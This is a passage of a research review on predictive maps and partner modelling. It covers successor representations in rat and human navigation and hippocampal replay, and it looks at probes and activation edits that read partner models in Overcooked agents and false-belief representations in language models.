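These tasks involve only two or three steps. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) used a maze with 100 squares. Nine rats searched a real version for a hidden goal, and 18 people searched a virtual one. The researchers removed some squares to leave gaps and changed the layout every ten trials, for 25 layouts in all. They then calculated how likely three simulated learners would be to make each rat's or person's moves.

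The SR learner fit best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free learner, which stores only the value of each action, fit worst for both species. People's routes in the first five trials of a new layout most resembled the model-based learner's, and later became more like the SR learner's. That fits the idea that people plan carefully when a situation is new and then rely on what they have stored.

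The model-based learner reached the goal more often than the other two learners, and its success rate was the closest to the people's. Only a comparison of individual moves showed that the people's choices were more like the SR learner's. We could learn just as little about a robot's model of its partner from the robot's score.

However, De Cothi and colleagues compared only three simple learners, and a planner with a faulty memory might have matched the behaviour as well as the SR did. Behaviour also cannot show where in the brain a prediction is stored.

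### Place cells that did not change

Adding a barrier changes the routes an animal can take, but it also changes the shape of the room and how the animal moves through it. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, separated these effects using four identical boxes joined by swinging doors. They could lock a door without the rat seeing or feeling any difference until it pushed on the door. They recorded from five rats with all the doors open, and again with either one door locked or every door locked in one direction.

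Within the first quarter of a session, the rats learned to push less on locked doors than on open ones, but their place cells showed no matching change. When one door was locked, only 13 of 261 place cells changed in a way that might have reflected the lock, no more than changed between two sessions with identical doors. The size, position and firing rate of place fields near the doors stayed the same. Most of these fields didn't extend through the doorway even when the door was open.

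This is a serious problem for the theory, because in simulations by Stachenfeld and colleagues, cells change when a path closes. Stachenfeld and colleagues did say that place fields should change only gradually, as an animal gains experience of the new situation. But Duvelle and colleagues point out that the SR model reproduces changes in earlier experiments that took about as long as their own sessions. They suggest that SR-like patterns may appear when animals repeat the same routes and so have a more consistent policy. By contrast, in the periods they analyzed, the rats were searching for food in all directions.

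The results with barriers could also be explained by place cells receiving input from other cells that respond to nearby walls. *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment* reports that when part of a maze changed shape, only the place fields in that part changed, as this explanation predicts. The SR also predicts mostly local changes, so that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The results with locked doors are better evidence because the walls didn't move.

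Another possibility is that the predictions are outside CA1, the part of the hippocampus where Duvelle and colleagues recorded. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* examines the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. An SR that accounts for how rodents tend to move described firing there better than a model based on location or one based on boundaries. The predictions also extended further into the future than in CA1. The rats in Duvelle and colleagues' experiment spent at least 30 seconds in each box before the next trial, so a forecast of only the next few seconds would have changed little when a door was locked. A longer forecast would have changed more, so recordings from the subiculum in the same maze could test whether the predictions are there.

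### Predictions produced when needed

The hippocampus may also produce predictions without storing them in its place fields. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the room. Neuroscientists call this replay. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) recorded replay in rats searching for chocolate among transparent barriers. Before each session, they put six barriers in a new arrangement, one of 924 possible.

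Replay adapted quickly to changes in the barriers. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the replayed paths fitted the current arrangement better than they fitted 95% of the other arrangements. A rat was also more likely to visit the well with a regular reward after a replay that ended there. Place fields changed much less than replay did. A cell's field was stable in 58% of comparisons between consecutive sessions, and many of the unstable cells seemed to respond to whether a barrier was nearby.

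The hippocampus therefore held information about the new routes, mostly in the order in which its cells fired. Averaging each cell's activity at each location would have missed most of it. A probe on a robot's network could miss information in the same way if the network works out a person's next steps one at a time, when it needs them. The probe would have to cover the whole sequence of activations.

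Replay of this kind looks more like model-based planning than a stored SR. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* argues that an SR can't adapt efficiently when an environment's structure changes, and that it depends too much on the agent's policy. Its model instead uses a default representation, a related set of predictions that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. The simulated replays avoided new barriers, as the rats' did, but the modellers supplied the barriers' positions, which a real rat has to discover.

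In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) propose that the hippocampus combines representations the brain already has. Some cells outside the hippocampus represent the direction and distance to a wall, an object or a reward. A place cell could link one of these representations to a location, so that its firing means roughly "here, with the reward three steps north". In a new room, the animal would only have to form new links between familiar representations. By contrast, the animal has to learn an SR from its movements through the room.

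On this theory, replay creates the links for places the animal isn't visiting. Bakermans and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats with a regular feeding place and found that after replays there, cells fired more at the locations where they had fired during the replay. They also found, in the data on locked doors, that cells that fired outside their usual fields while a rat sat at a closed door were more likely to gain new fields later. They call this second result only suggestive, because the recordings captured too few cells at once to decode the replays.

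Their theory allows that an SR might develop later, once an environment becomes familiar. Other theories concern what counts as a state. Some hippocampal cells fire on a particular lap of a track when the animal has to count laps. An SR over locations can't explain this, since the locations are the same on every lap. Bakermans and colleagues note that models that infer hidden states from sequences of experience account for such cells.

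The behavioural evidence that people use something like a successor representation is stronger than the evidence that place cells contain one. Damage to the hippocampus impairs the planning of new routes, so the region is important for planning. But damage removes all of the region's functions, so the impairment can't be traced to the loss of one kind of prediction.

### From one's own future to someone else's

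The maze experiments concern where the animal or person in the maze will go next. To predict a partner, the brain would need a second successor representation (SR), based on the partner's policy, and would have to keep it separate from the first.

Experiments in which people watch events they don't control come closer. The experimenters' random walk set the order of the abstract pictures, so any predictions in the hippocampus were about something the viewer didn't control. The people in the first revaluation experiment were also only watching. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) repeatedly showed people a sequence of four items, A-B-C-D, and report successor-like activity in both the hippocampus and the early visual cortex. Brains apparently form such predictions even about events that people only watch.

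But a series of pictures has no goals and doesn't react to the viewer. An observer may predict another person's habits using the same simple association, that B follows A, without modeling what that person wants. To test whether a brain holds an SR for someone else, an experimenter would have to change that person's policy while keeping the observer's own route and rewards the same, then look for a matching change in the observer's brain activity.

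An SR can also describe a social network, with people as the states and conversations as the transitions. If Ann usually talks to Ben and Ben to Cara, an SR predicts that gossip that reaches Ann will soon reach Cara. This is useful for predicting how information moves through a group, but a robot could not use it to predict whether Ben is about to take a hinge.

### Borrowing the revaluation test for an AI

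The hippocampal evidence doesn't show that an artificial network contains a successor representation (SR), since brains and networks can solve the same problem in different ways. The revaluation test also applies to artificial networks because it depends only on what a predictor has stored.

Suppose a robot has often watched a person walk from the bench to the shelf and then to the sink. Researchers have fitted a probe for "the person will go to the sink", and it reads 0.9 when the person is at the bench. The person then starts going from the shelf to the door instead, and for a while the robot sees only this second half of the walk. The researchers then place the person back at the bench and take a reading before anyone moves.

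If the reading has dropped, the network has combined the old first step with the new second one, as a model-based planner would. If it is still 0.9 at the bench but close to 0 at the shelf, the network has probably stored a long-range prediction that will change only after the robot observes the whole walk. For comparison, the researchers can keep the person's habits the same and change the robot's task, for example by giving it a reason to keep the sink clear. A robot that uses either kind of prediction should adapt to the new task at once.

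The speed of the change is informative too. Stachenfeld and colleagues describe a simple learning rule for the SR, which here comes down to

new reading = old reading + *η* × (reading at the next place − old reading).

They mostly set the learning rate *η* to 0.1. With a reading of 0 at the shelf, each complete walk lowers the reading at the bench by a tenth of its value, from 0.9 to 0.81 and then to 0.73. The reading falls below half its original value after seven walks.

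Many networks have fixed weights during use, so they run no such rule and can adapt only through activations that retain recent observations. A slow change might then be reasonable, because one unusual walk is weak evidence of a new habit. The researchers should compare the readings with those of an ideal observer that has seen the same walks. They should also compare a robot that saw only the second half of each walk with one that saw the same number of complete walks.

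The locked doors suggest that the person should look and move the same way at the bench before and after the change, so that the probe can't just detect a difference in the camera image. The researchers should also fit the probe before the change and keep it fixed, because refitting would pull it towards the person's new behaviour. Even if the reading then changes, they would need an intervention to show that the robot uses the updated prediction.

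## Overcooked agents: partner models that form without being trained for

ToMnet predicts other agents because its training rewarded correct predictions. An AI that works with people usually has a different goal, such as finishing a task, so any model of its partner has to form as a by-product. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for such models in agents that play the cooking game Overcooked. They found information about the partner in the agents' memory, and found more of it when the agent could decide what its partner worked on.

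### A cook who assigns the work

Making a soup in this version of the game involves two subtasks, putting ingredients into a pot and serving the soup (fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it). Mon-Williams and colleagues built each partner from two trained networks, one per subtask, and limited how often each network could act. A partner might therefore be quick with ingredients but slow at serving, or the reverse. The agent did not receive these speeds as input, so it could learn them only from what happened in the kitchen.

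The agent was a recurrent network. Its memory, called the hidden state, was a list of 128 numbers that it updated at every step of the game. The agent earned rewards only for delivered soups, except during the first 5 million steps of training, when it also earned shrinking bonuses for filling pots and cooking. Training did not reward predictions about the partner, and no part of the network was reserved for them. However, the agent did have an unusual action that set its partner's subtask.

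That action makes it useful for the agent to know how fast its partner is at each subtask. Suppose each subtask takes ten actions and the agent acts every second step. Its partner also acts every second step when handling ingredients, but only every eighth step when serving. If the partner handles the ingredients, each cook finishes in 20 steps, and an episode of 400 steps produces about 20 soups. If the partner serves, each soup takes 80 steps and the episode produces about 5. A partner that is fast at serving but slow with ingredients should serve instead. An agent that can't assign subtasks should do whichever one its partner isn't doing, however fast the partner is.

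When tested with new partners, agents trained with a range of partners outperformed both agents trained with a single partner and agents without memory. They also divided the work better, so their partners spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at.

### Partner speed in the hidden state

Mon-Williams and colleagues then ran the trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchens, 20 times for each combination. They averaged the hidden state from the start of an episode up to a chosen moment, and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from that average. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 runs and tested them on the other four.

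At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet observed its partner. Their accuracy then rose in all three training conditions, but by different amounts.

| Training condition | Partners in training | Could assign subtasks | How well probes read partner speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Many | Yes | Best |
| Single partner | One | Yes | Less well |
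| No influence | Many | No | Worst |

Surprisingly, agents that had met many partners but could not direct them carried less information about speed than agents that had met only one. Meeting many partners was evidently not enough to produce a partner model.

A kitchen changes faster when the partner is fast, and a recurrent network's memory will probably pick up some trace of that whether or not the agent uses it. This could explain why even an agent with one training partner carries some information about its partner. The agents without influence may have learned to ignore differences between partners that never affected their own best move.

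Some of the gap in accuracy, however, may reflect a difference in the evidence the agents received. In the condition without influence, the partner changed subtasks halfway through so that the agent could observe its speed on both. The agent therefore got its evidence about one of the subtasks late, whereas an agent with influence could test its partner on either one at any time.

The probes may also have detected the agent's own decisions. An agent that assigns work well has fast servers do the serving, and its hidden state presumably records who is serving. A probe could then predict the partner's speed from the assignment, just as a probe on the workbench robot could detect that the arm is about to move. Researchers could rule this out by comparing only episodes in which the partners had the same assignments.

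Finally, the same 46 partners appeared in the probes' training and test data. A probe with 128 inputs could learn each partner's speed separately, even if the hidden state did not arrange partners by speed. Plots of the hidden states suggest such an arrangement, but a test on partners left out of the probes' training would be better evidence.

### New partners and blind agents

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent on 600-step episodes, and in half of these the partner changed at a random moment. They then tested the agent with a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and at step 300 replaced this partner with one that had the opposite strengths.

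Soup production fell after the partner switch and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned ingredient tasks before the switch and serving tasks after it. Its hidden state also moved from the region typical of episodes with the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second. The agent therefore updated its information about the partner during play, without any change to its weights.

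A third experiment used "blind" agents, which received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners handled only ingredients and varied in how often they made random moves instead of useful ones. Tested with six new partners in each kitchen, blind agents trained with a range of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average. Agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

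Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that blind agents also model their partners. The scores are weaker evidence than a probe would provide, because a blind agent might have learned a single routine that works fairly well with both good and bad partners. To show that the agent models its partner, researchers would need to read the partner's competence from the agent's memory, or at least show that the agent behaves differently with different partners.

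### Where to look for a partner model

These results suggest looking for partner models first in systems whose best action depends on the partner. A model of the person is very useful to a workbench robot that decides whether the person should sand the door or fit the hinges, but of little use to one that hands over parts on a fixed schedule.

Influence over the partner can create this dependence but doesn't guarantee it. Mon-Williams and colleagues had to limit their agent's speed. A faster agent could still assign subtasks, but it settled on a policy that ignored what its partner was good at, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. The blind agents couldn't assign subtasks because their partners only ever did one, but a partner's competence still affected how much of the work the agent should take on.

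*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows how a search for partner models can fail even when agents predict each other almost perfectly. In its game, four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and they share a reward for correct guesses. When the four trained together, recurrent agents scored 9.97, close to the maximum. Agents with no memory and no input scored 9.23, because the group had settled on habits that made everyone easy to guess.

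When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with programs that followed their own fixed rules, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62. The agents' expectations were right only for the partners they had trained with. Such expectations are built into the weights and don't vary with what the partner does, so a probe can read little from the activations.

The same kinds of network did learn to track their partners when the task required it. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside programs that cycled through a series of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycle and predict the next action, and their own actions depended much more on what they had observed. Hanabi, a card game that researchers often use to test theory of mind, may not require such tracking, since agents without memory did almost as well as agents with it.

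If people adapt to an AI while testing it before release, they might hide the same weakness. Tests with partners who don't adapt would be more informative.

### From ability to expectation

The probes in the Overcooked study recovered the partner's ability, which is a trait, not an expectation about what the partner will do. An agent that represents its partner as a slow server could use that to predict when the next soup will be served. But the hidden state might instead hold only a rule such as "give this partner the ingredients", with no forecast of how long anything will take.

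A researcher could look for the forecast directly by training a probe on the agent's hidden state to predict outcomes such as whether a partner assigned to serve will deliver a soup within 30 steps. A predictive state representation (PSR) consists of predictions like this. Testing the probe on partners who work at the same speed but whose soups are at different stages would show whether the hidden state predicts events better than the partner's speed alone does.

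Mon-Williams and colleagues also did not edit the hidden state, so their results don't establish that the agent uses the information their probes found. The mid-episode switch changed both the memory and what the agent saw. A cleaner experiment would copy the hidden state from an episode with a fast server into an otherwise identical moment with a slow one, and see whether the agent assigns serving to its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar experiment for future work, in which the agent would start an episode with the memory left over from an earlier one with the same partner, to see whether it adapts sooner.

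All the agents' partners were programs. Those in the assignment experiments were the same two networks running at different speeds, and they always obeyed the agent's assignments. A person told to serve might refuse, or might comply but lose patience. An agent's influence over people is therefore less certain, and its partner model would have to include how they react to being directed.

### Three corridors and a failed edit

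Calvin Cao tried an edit of this kind on a smaller scale in a personal blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026). Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and must reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's. They lose points if they collide in a corridor, so each has a reason to work out where the other is going.

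Cao trained a linear probe to read the partner's intended corridor from an agent's memory, and scored it with F1, which combines how often the probe is right when it names a corridor with how many of that corridor's true cases it finds. The score rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing among three corridors would give, to 0.903 five steps later.

This target is closer to an expectation than speed is, because it concerns where the partner will go. But the agent can see its partner, and after five steps the partner's position may largely reveal its corridor. As with the hand position at the workbench, a second probe given only the partner's position would show how much the agent's memory adds.

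To test whether the agent used the information, Cao took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the agent's memory and added it to that memory during play. The probabilities of the agent's next moves shifted slightly, but the longer course of play did not change. Only the edit for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction, and that effect was just 1.35 times as large.

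Both measurements are useful. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents interact, one altered action changes the history on which all later decisions depend. Researchers therefore need to let play continue after an edit, because a small immediate shift can lead to a large difference later, though it did not in Cao's experiment.

Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor, but the policy may use a different one. For example, if an agent's memory held only two numbers, both of which rose when the partner headed right, the probe could use the first and the policy the second. The probe would be accurate, but adding to the first number would not change the agent's behaviour. Cao's network had far more room for such a mismatch, because its final linear step turned 2,016 numbers into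 256. At least 1,760 independent directions in the input therefore could not affect the output of that step. The network may also have spread the information thinly over many dimensions.

It is also possible that the agent did not use its information about the partner's corridor at all, or that the edit faded because the agent could still see where its partner was going. If copying in the whole memory from an episode with a different partner goal also changed nothing, that would rule out a badly chosen direction as the reason.

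The two agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao considers a major confound. The same network had to guess the partner's corridor and turn the partner's goal into moves, so it might have recognised its own habits instead of learning to interpret another agent. Training the agents separately would remove this problem. For research on human partners, it would also be worth testing with partners that move in unfamiliar ways.

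Cao then tried the method on ready-made Overcooked agents, whose networks compress the view of the kitchen into 64 numbers. Injecting a probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. But Cao could not tell what the agent now represented, because the 64 numbers had no clear link to places in the kitchen. A drop in score shows that an edit had an effect, but damage to the network would also lower the score.

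### Edits that changed behaviour

Other experiments have had more success with interventions. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with separate networks on a task they had also given to mice. Each agent had to reach a port on its own side of a barrier and poke it within two steps of its partner. The ports moved between trials, so the agents could not rely on fixed timing.

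Information about the partner accounted for more of the network's activity when the task required cooperation than when each agent earned rewards alone. This fits the results from Overcooked, although in this task neither agent could give the other orders. Jiang and colleagues also found "proceed" units, which were most active when both agents were near their ports, and "hold" units, which were most active when the agent was near its port but its partner was still far away.

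Removing the proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing the hold units barely changed the number of pokes but led to more misses, where one agent poked without the other. Removing random units had little effect, even when Jiang and colleagues removed enough of them to account for the same amount of variation in activity.

The result for the hold units is more informative. Damage to any unit that drives poking would reduce pokes, but with the hold units damaged, the agents kept poking at the wrong times, so they evidently used information about the partner. That information was mainly the partner's position, which the agent could see. A distant partner is a good reason to wait, even for an agent that doesn't predict when the partner will arrive.

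An edit can also be far more precise than removing units. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict two simple programs that respond to each other's outputs. The network kept its beliefs about the two programs in separate subspaces. The researchers replaced the belief about one program with the belief that a different history would have produced. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and those of an ideal observer with the new belief.

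Their edit may have worked better partly because they replaced a belief with one the network could have formed itself, while Cao added a single direction of a chosen size. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the network only had to output a prediction, while Cao's agent had to turn any expectation into a plan. Their method did not work for every pair of programs they tried, and the transformer observed the programs without acting with them.

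Correcting a mistaken model is easier if designers decide in advance where in the network the information will go. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Before choosing an action, the network had to output facts about the opposing team, such as its strategy and its members' positions, and it was trained on the correct answers. On real robots, many of these outputs were wrong and the defenders won 25% of their games. When a program replaced the wrong values with correct ones during play, they won 95%.

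Most of the gain came from knowing where the opponents were. Correcting only their positions and orientations gave a win rate of 80%, and correcting everything except their strategy gave 60%. Each figure comes from about 20 games, so the differences are rough estimates.

Another version of the network had fewer named facts and passed the remaining information through an unlabelled channel. Correcting its named facts did not help, because the errors about positions and orientations were in the other channel. Partner models that form by themselves are likely to pose the same difficulty, since a network need not keep all its information about a partner where a researcher finds some of it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) instead changes named concepts to test whether a team has learned to coordinate and to identify "lazy" agents.

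### Overcooked with human partners

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an Overcooked agent an explicit partner model. The model sorts partners into types, predicts what each type would do next, and gives more weight to the types whose predicted actions match what the partner did. The weights are numbers that an engineer can read directly.

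Their design also handles partners who change strategy. Suppose the agent knows two types, A and B, and puts the odds of B at one in a million. It then sees a run of actions that B would take with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. Each action multiplies the odds of B by 4, so B becomes the likelier type only after ten of them. If the agent splits a tenth of the total probability equally between the types after every action, B's probability can't fall below 5%, and two actions are enough. In simulations where the partner's strategy changed halfway through, a version without this step kept treating the partner as the old type and earned less. In a study with 119 people, the full agent scored higher than two alternatives.

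In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent both to earn rewards for soups and to predict the next state of the kitchen. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so predicting it well requires some expectation about the partner, though nobody has to label partners or sort them into types.

The agent trained with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of their own training. Linear probes on the agent's memory could distinguish these stages, with accuracy that grew as an episode went on. Probes on an agent that had trained only with copies of itself did not show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues then applied the same probes while 73 people played with the agent. The people classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the probes' classifications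 matched reported experience only loosely, and self-reported experience is itself a rough guide to skill.

Here researchers can read the agent's expectation without a probe, because the predicted kitchen shows the partner's expected position one step later. These predictions of people's movements were right more often than chance, and were more accurate for better players. Poor players may be harder to predict, and the simulated partners in training may also have resembled good players more closely.

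The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to add another. With a less trained partner, it put the onion in a different pot that needed only one more, so at least one soup got cooked.

Removing the prediction task from training made the agent coordinate less well with new partners, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the task helps. They conclude that the memory captures a partner's broad level of skill, not what the partner will do next. Because the agent chooses its action from its memory and not from the predicted kitchen, overwriting a wrong forecast would not change its behaviour. An engineer would have to correct the memory itself.

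## Language models: probes for what others believe

Unlike the Overcooked agents, which learned about their partners by playing with them, language models learn mostly by predicting text. Much of that text describes people who know different things, and keeping track of what a character has seen helps a model predict what the character will say next. Researchers have therefore searched these models for representations of other people's beliefs, mostly using false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne.

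The models' answers alone don't settle whether they represent what others believe. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind, but simple changes to a test can still make them fail. Open models that researchers can run themselves do worse. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of these open models 192 short passages in which one character puts down an object and another moves it, with or without the first character's knowledge. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the first character had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people.

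A good score can also come from a shortcut. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes about the colour of an object. When the story mentioned only one colour, copying it was enough, and the model was right 94% of the time. When the story mentioned two colours, the model was right 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing between them. A failure on one version of a story doesn't show how a model got another version right, although critics take such failures as evidence that models imitate an understanding of belief. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it reached the right answer.

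### Reading a barista's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) began this search in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* with stories from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with the oat milk a customer asked for, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and gave the statement two labels, one for Noor's view and one for the view of a reader who knows everything.

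| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | Would Noor agree? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

They ran the stories through two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. An attention head is one of the many small components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They then trained two linear probes for each head, one for each label. In Mistral, the probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's view, the probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

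The result for Noor's view is more impressive. In this story, the statement is true whenever it mentions almond milk, so a probe for truth could rely on a single word. Noor's view depends on the combination of what the statement says and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe given only those two facts as separate numbers could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% suggests that the model had already combined them. It doesn't prove this, because layers mix their inputs in many ways, and the best score among many heads will be partly due to luck.

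Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by changing the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model answered questions about new stories. They pushed these activations in the direction that represented "the character believes this, but it is false". The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Edit | Character saw the event | Character missed it | Both versions right |
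|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column matters most, because an edit that made the model treat every character as mistaken would raise the scores for missed events and lower the others. That may be most of what the edit did in DeepSeek, which got both versions right about as often as before. Mistral got both right almost twice as often, so its edit must have done more than make the model treat characters as mistaken more often.

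The same approach has since worked on video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in a model that processes video carry information about what a character believes. A robot with a camera would have to form its beliefs about people from similar input.

### Bigger models and reworded stories

Two small models are too few to support broad conclusions. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Even in the smallest, a probe could tell with 95% accuracy whether a statement was true, and this information generally appeared in the first few layers. That is consistent with the suspicion that a single word reveals whether the statement is true.

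Information about the character's view appeared only in the middle layers and increased with model size. At around 12 or 13 billion parameters, probes reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2 but only about 60% in Pythia, an older family of models trained on about a seventh as much text. Further training to follow instructions and hold conversations raised accuracy by 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but made little difference in the largest.

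Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the wording around the statement. Probes for the character's view generally became less accurate when the researchers inserted ten random tokens or added a statement from an unrelated story. Accuracy also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task easier. Only spelling out what the character believed at the start helped. Probes for the truth of the statement remained accurate throughout. If a robot's model of its partner is this fragile, a probe tested in a quiet workshop may fail when there is unrelated speech in the background.

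They also corrected wrong answers with a simpler edit than Zhu and colleagues used. They averaged the difference in activations between the right and wrong completions of many stories, then added this average to the model's activations while it answered. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, accuracy rose from 56% to 94% on stories where the character missed the event, and from 47% to 91% on getting both versions right.

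Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the added vector as the direction for taking someone else's perspective, but it might also push the model towards correct answers in general, because it was made by subtracting wrong completions from right ones. The vector improved scores on stories where the character saw everything, and on control stories where the event changed nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test the vector on equally hard questions that don't involve anyone's perspective.

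### How a model looks up a belief

Neither edit reveals the steps by which a model reaches its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced these steps in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other did. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". It does so as follows:

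1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each name and container with its order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these marks are at the words for the drinks. The activations at "coffee" now hold "second character, second container", together with a mark for the drink itself, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks move to the last token of the text. Attention finds the matching marks at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
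4. The last token holds "second drink" until about layer 52. By layer 56, the model has used it to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model uses a stored mark to retrieve information when it is needed, instead of carrying that information forward through the text. Because the question comes at the end of the story, storing marks means the model doesn't have to prepare every possible answer in advance.

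To test this account, they used a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The right answer to the same question is then "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. When they copied from layers after 56, the model output "tea", as expected if those activations contain the answer itself. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original, which is what the model would retrieve if the copied activations carried the mark "first drink". An edit that only damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce this mistake across 80 pairs of stories.

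If the story says that Carla can watch Bob, she should also know what is in the bottle. The model attaches a separate mark to the sentence about watching. Between layers 24 and 31, later tokens use this mark to retrieve information about Bob, probably his order mark, although Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what that information is. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the model was 95.7% accurate when neither character could see the other and 99% accurate when the story said who could see whom. They analysed only stories that the model got right, so their account doesn't explain its errors.

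The model therefore computes Carla's belief largely when someone asks about it. A probe applied at the end of the story, before the question, might detect only the marks. Replay in rats posed a similar problem.

But Carla is never mistaken in this story. She either knows what a container holds or has no idea, and matching the marks would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" equally well. Steele and colleagues studied characters with false beliefs. In their main example, Anna believes a red cup is blue. The model has to store both colours and report the one the question is about.

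Steele and colleagues found that the model does these two jobs in different places. A small part of the activations holds the colour, whether believed or real. An edit designed to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also had about 90% of its full effect on the answer about reality. Another part, at the end of the question, selects whether to report the colour Anna believes in or the real one. They copied this part from the activations for a text about a different object in a third colour, and inserted it into those for a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model switched to the colour Anna believed in and never mentioned the third one. When they removed this part from one model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

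This matters for correcting a mistake. If a robot wrongly expects Anna to look for a red cup, it may represent her belief with the wrong colour, or it may represent her belief correctly but use its own view of the world to predict her action. In the second case, editing the colour in her represented belief would damage correct information.

### What a successful probe shows

Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the activations at the colour words. The probe identified with 100% accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. However, their edits show that the model selects between the two elsewhere, so the probe's accuracy doesn't establish where the model separates belief from fact. The attempt to redirect an agent in the three-corridor game may have failed for a similar reason.

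A probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, as with the hand position at the workbench. A powerful enough probe, trained on thousands of labelled stories, could learn that people who don't see a swap keep their old belief, even if the activations contained only the words of the story.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. To make one for these stories, a researcher could toss a coin for each character's name and use the result as the label for every story about that character. If Noor gets heads, all her stories have the label 1, whatever she believes. A probe can predict this label only by recognising names and memorising the result for each. If it scores nearly as well on this task as on beliefs, its belief score may reflect what the probe learned by itself rather than what the model represents.

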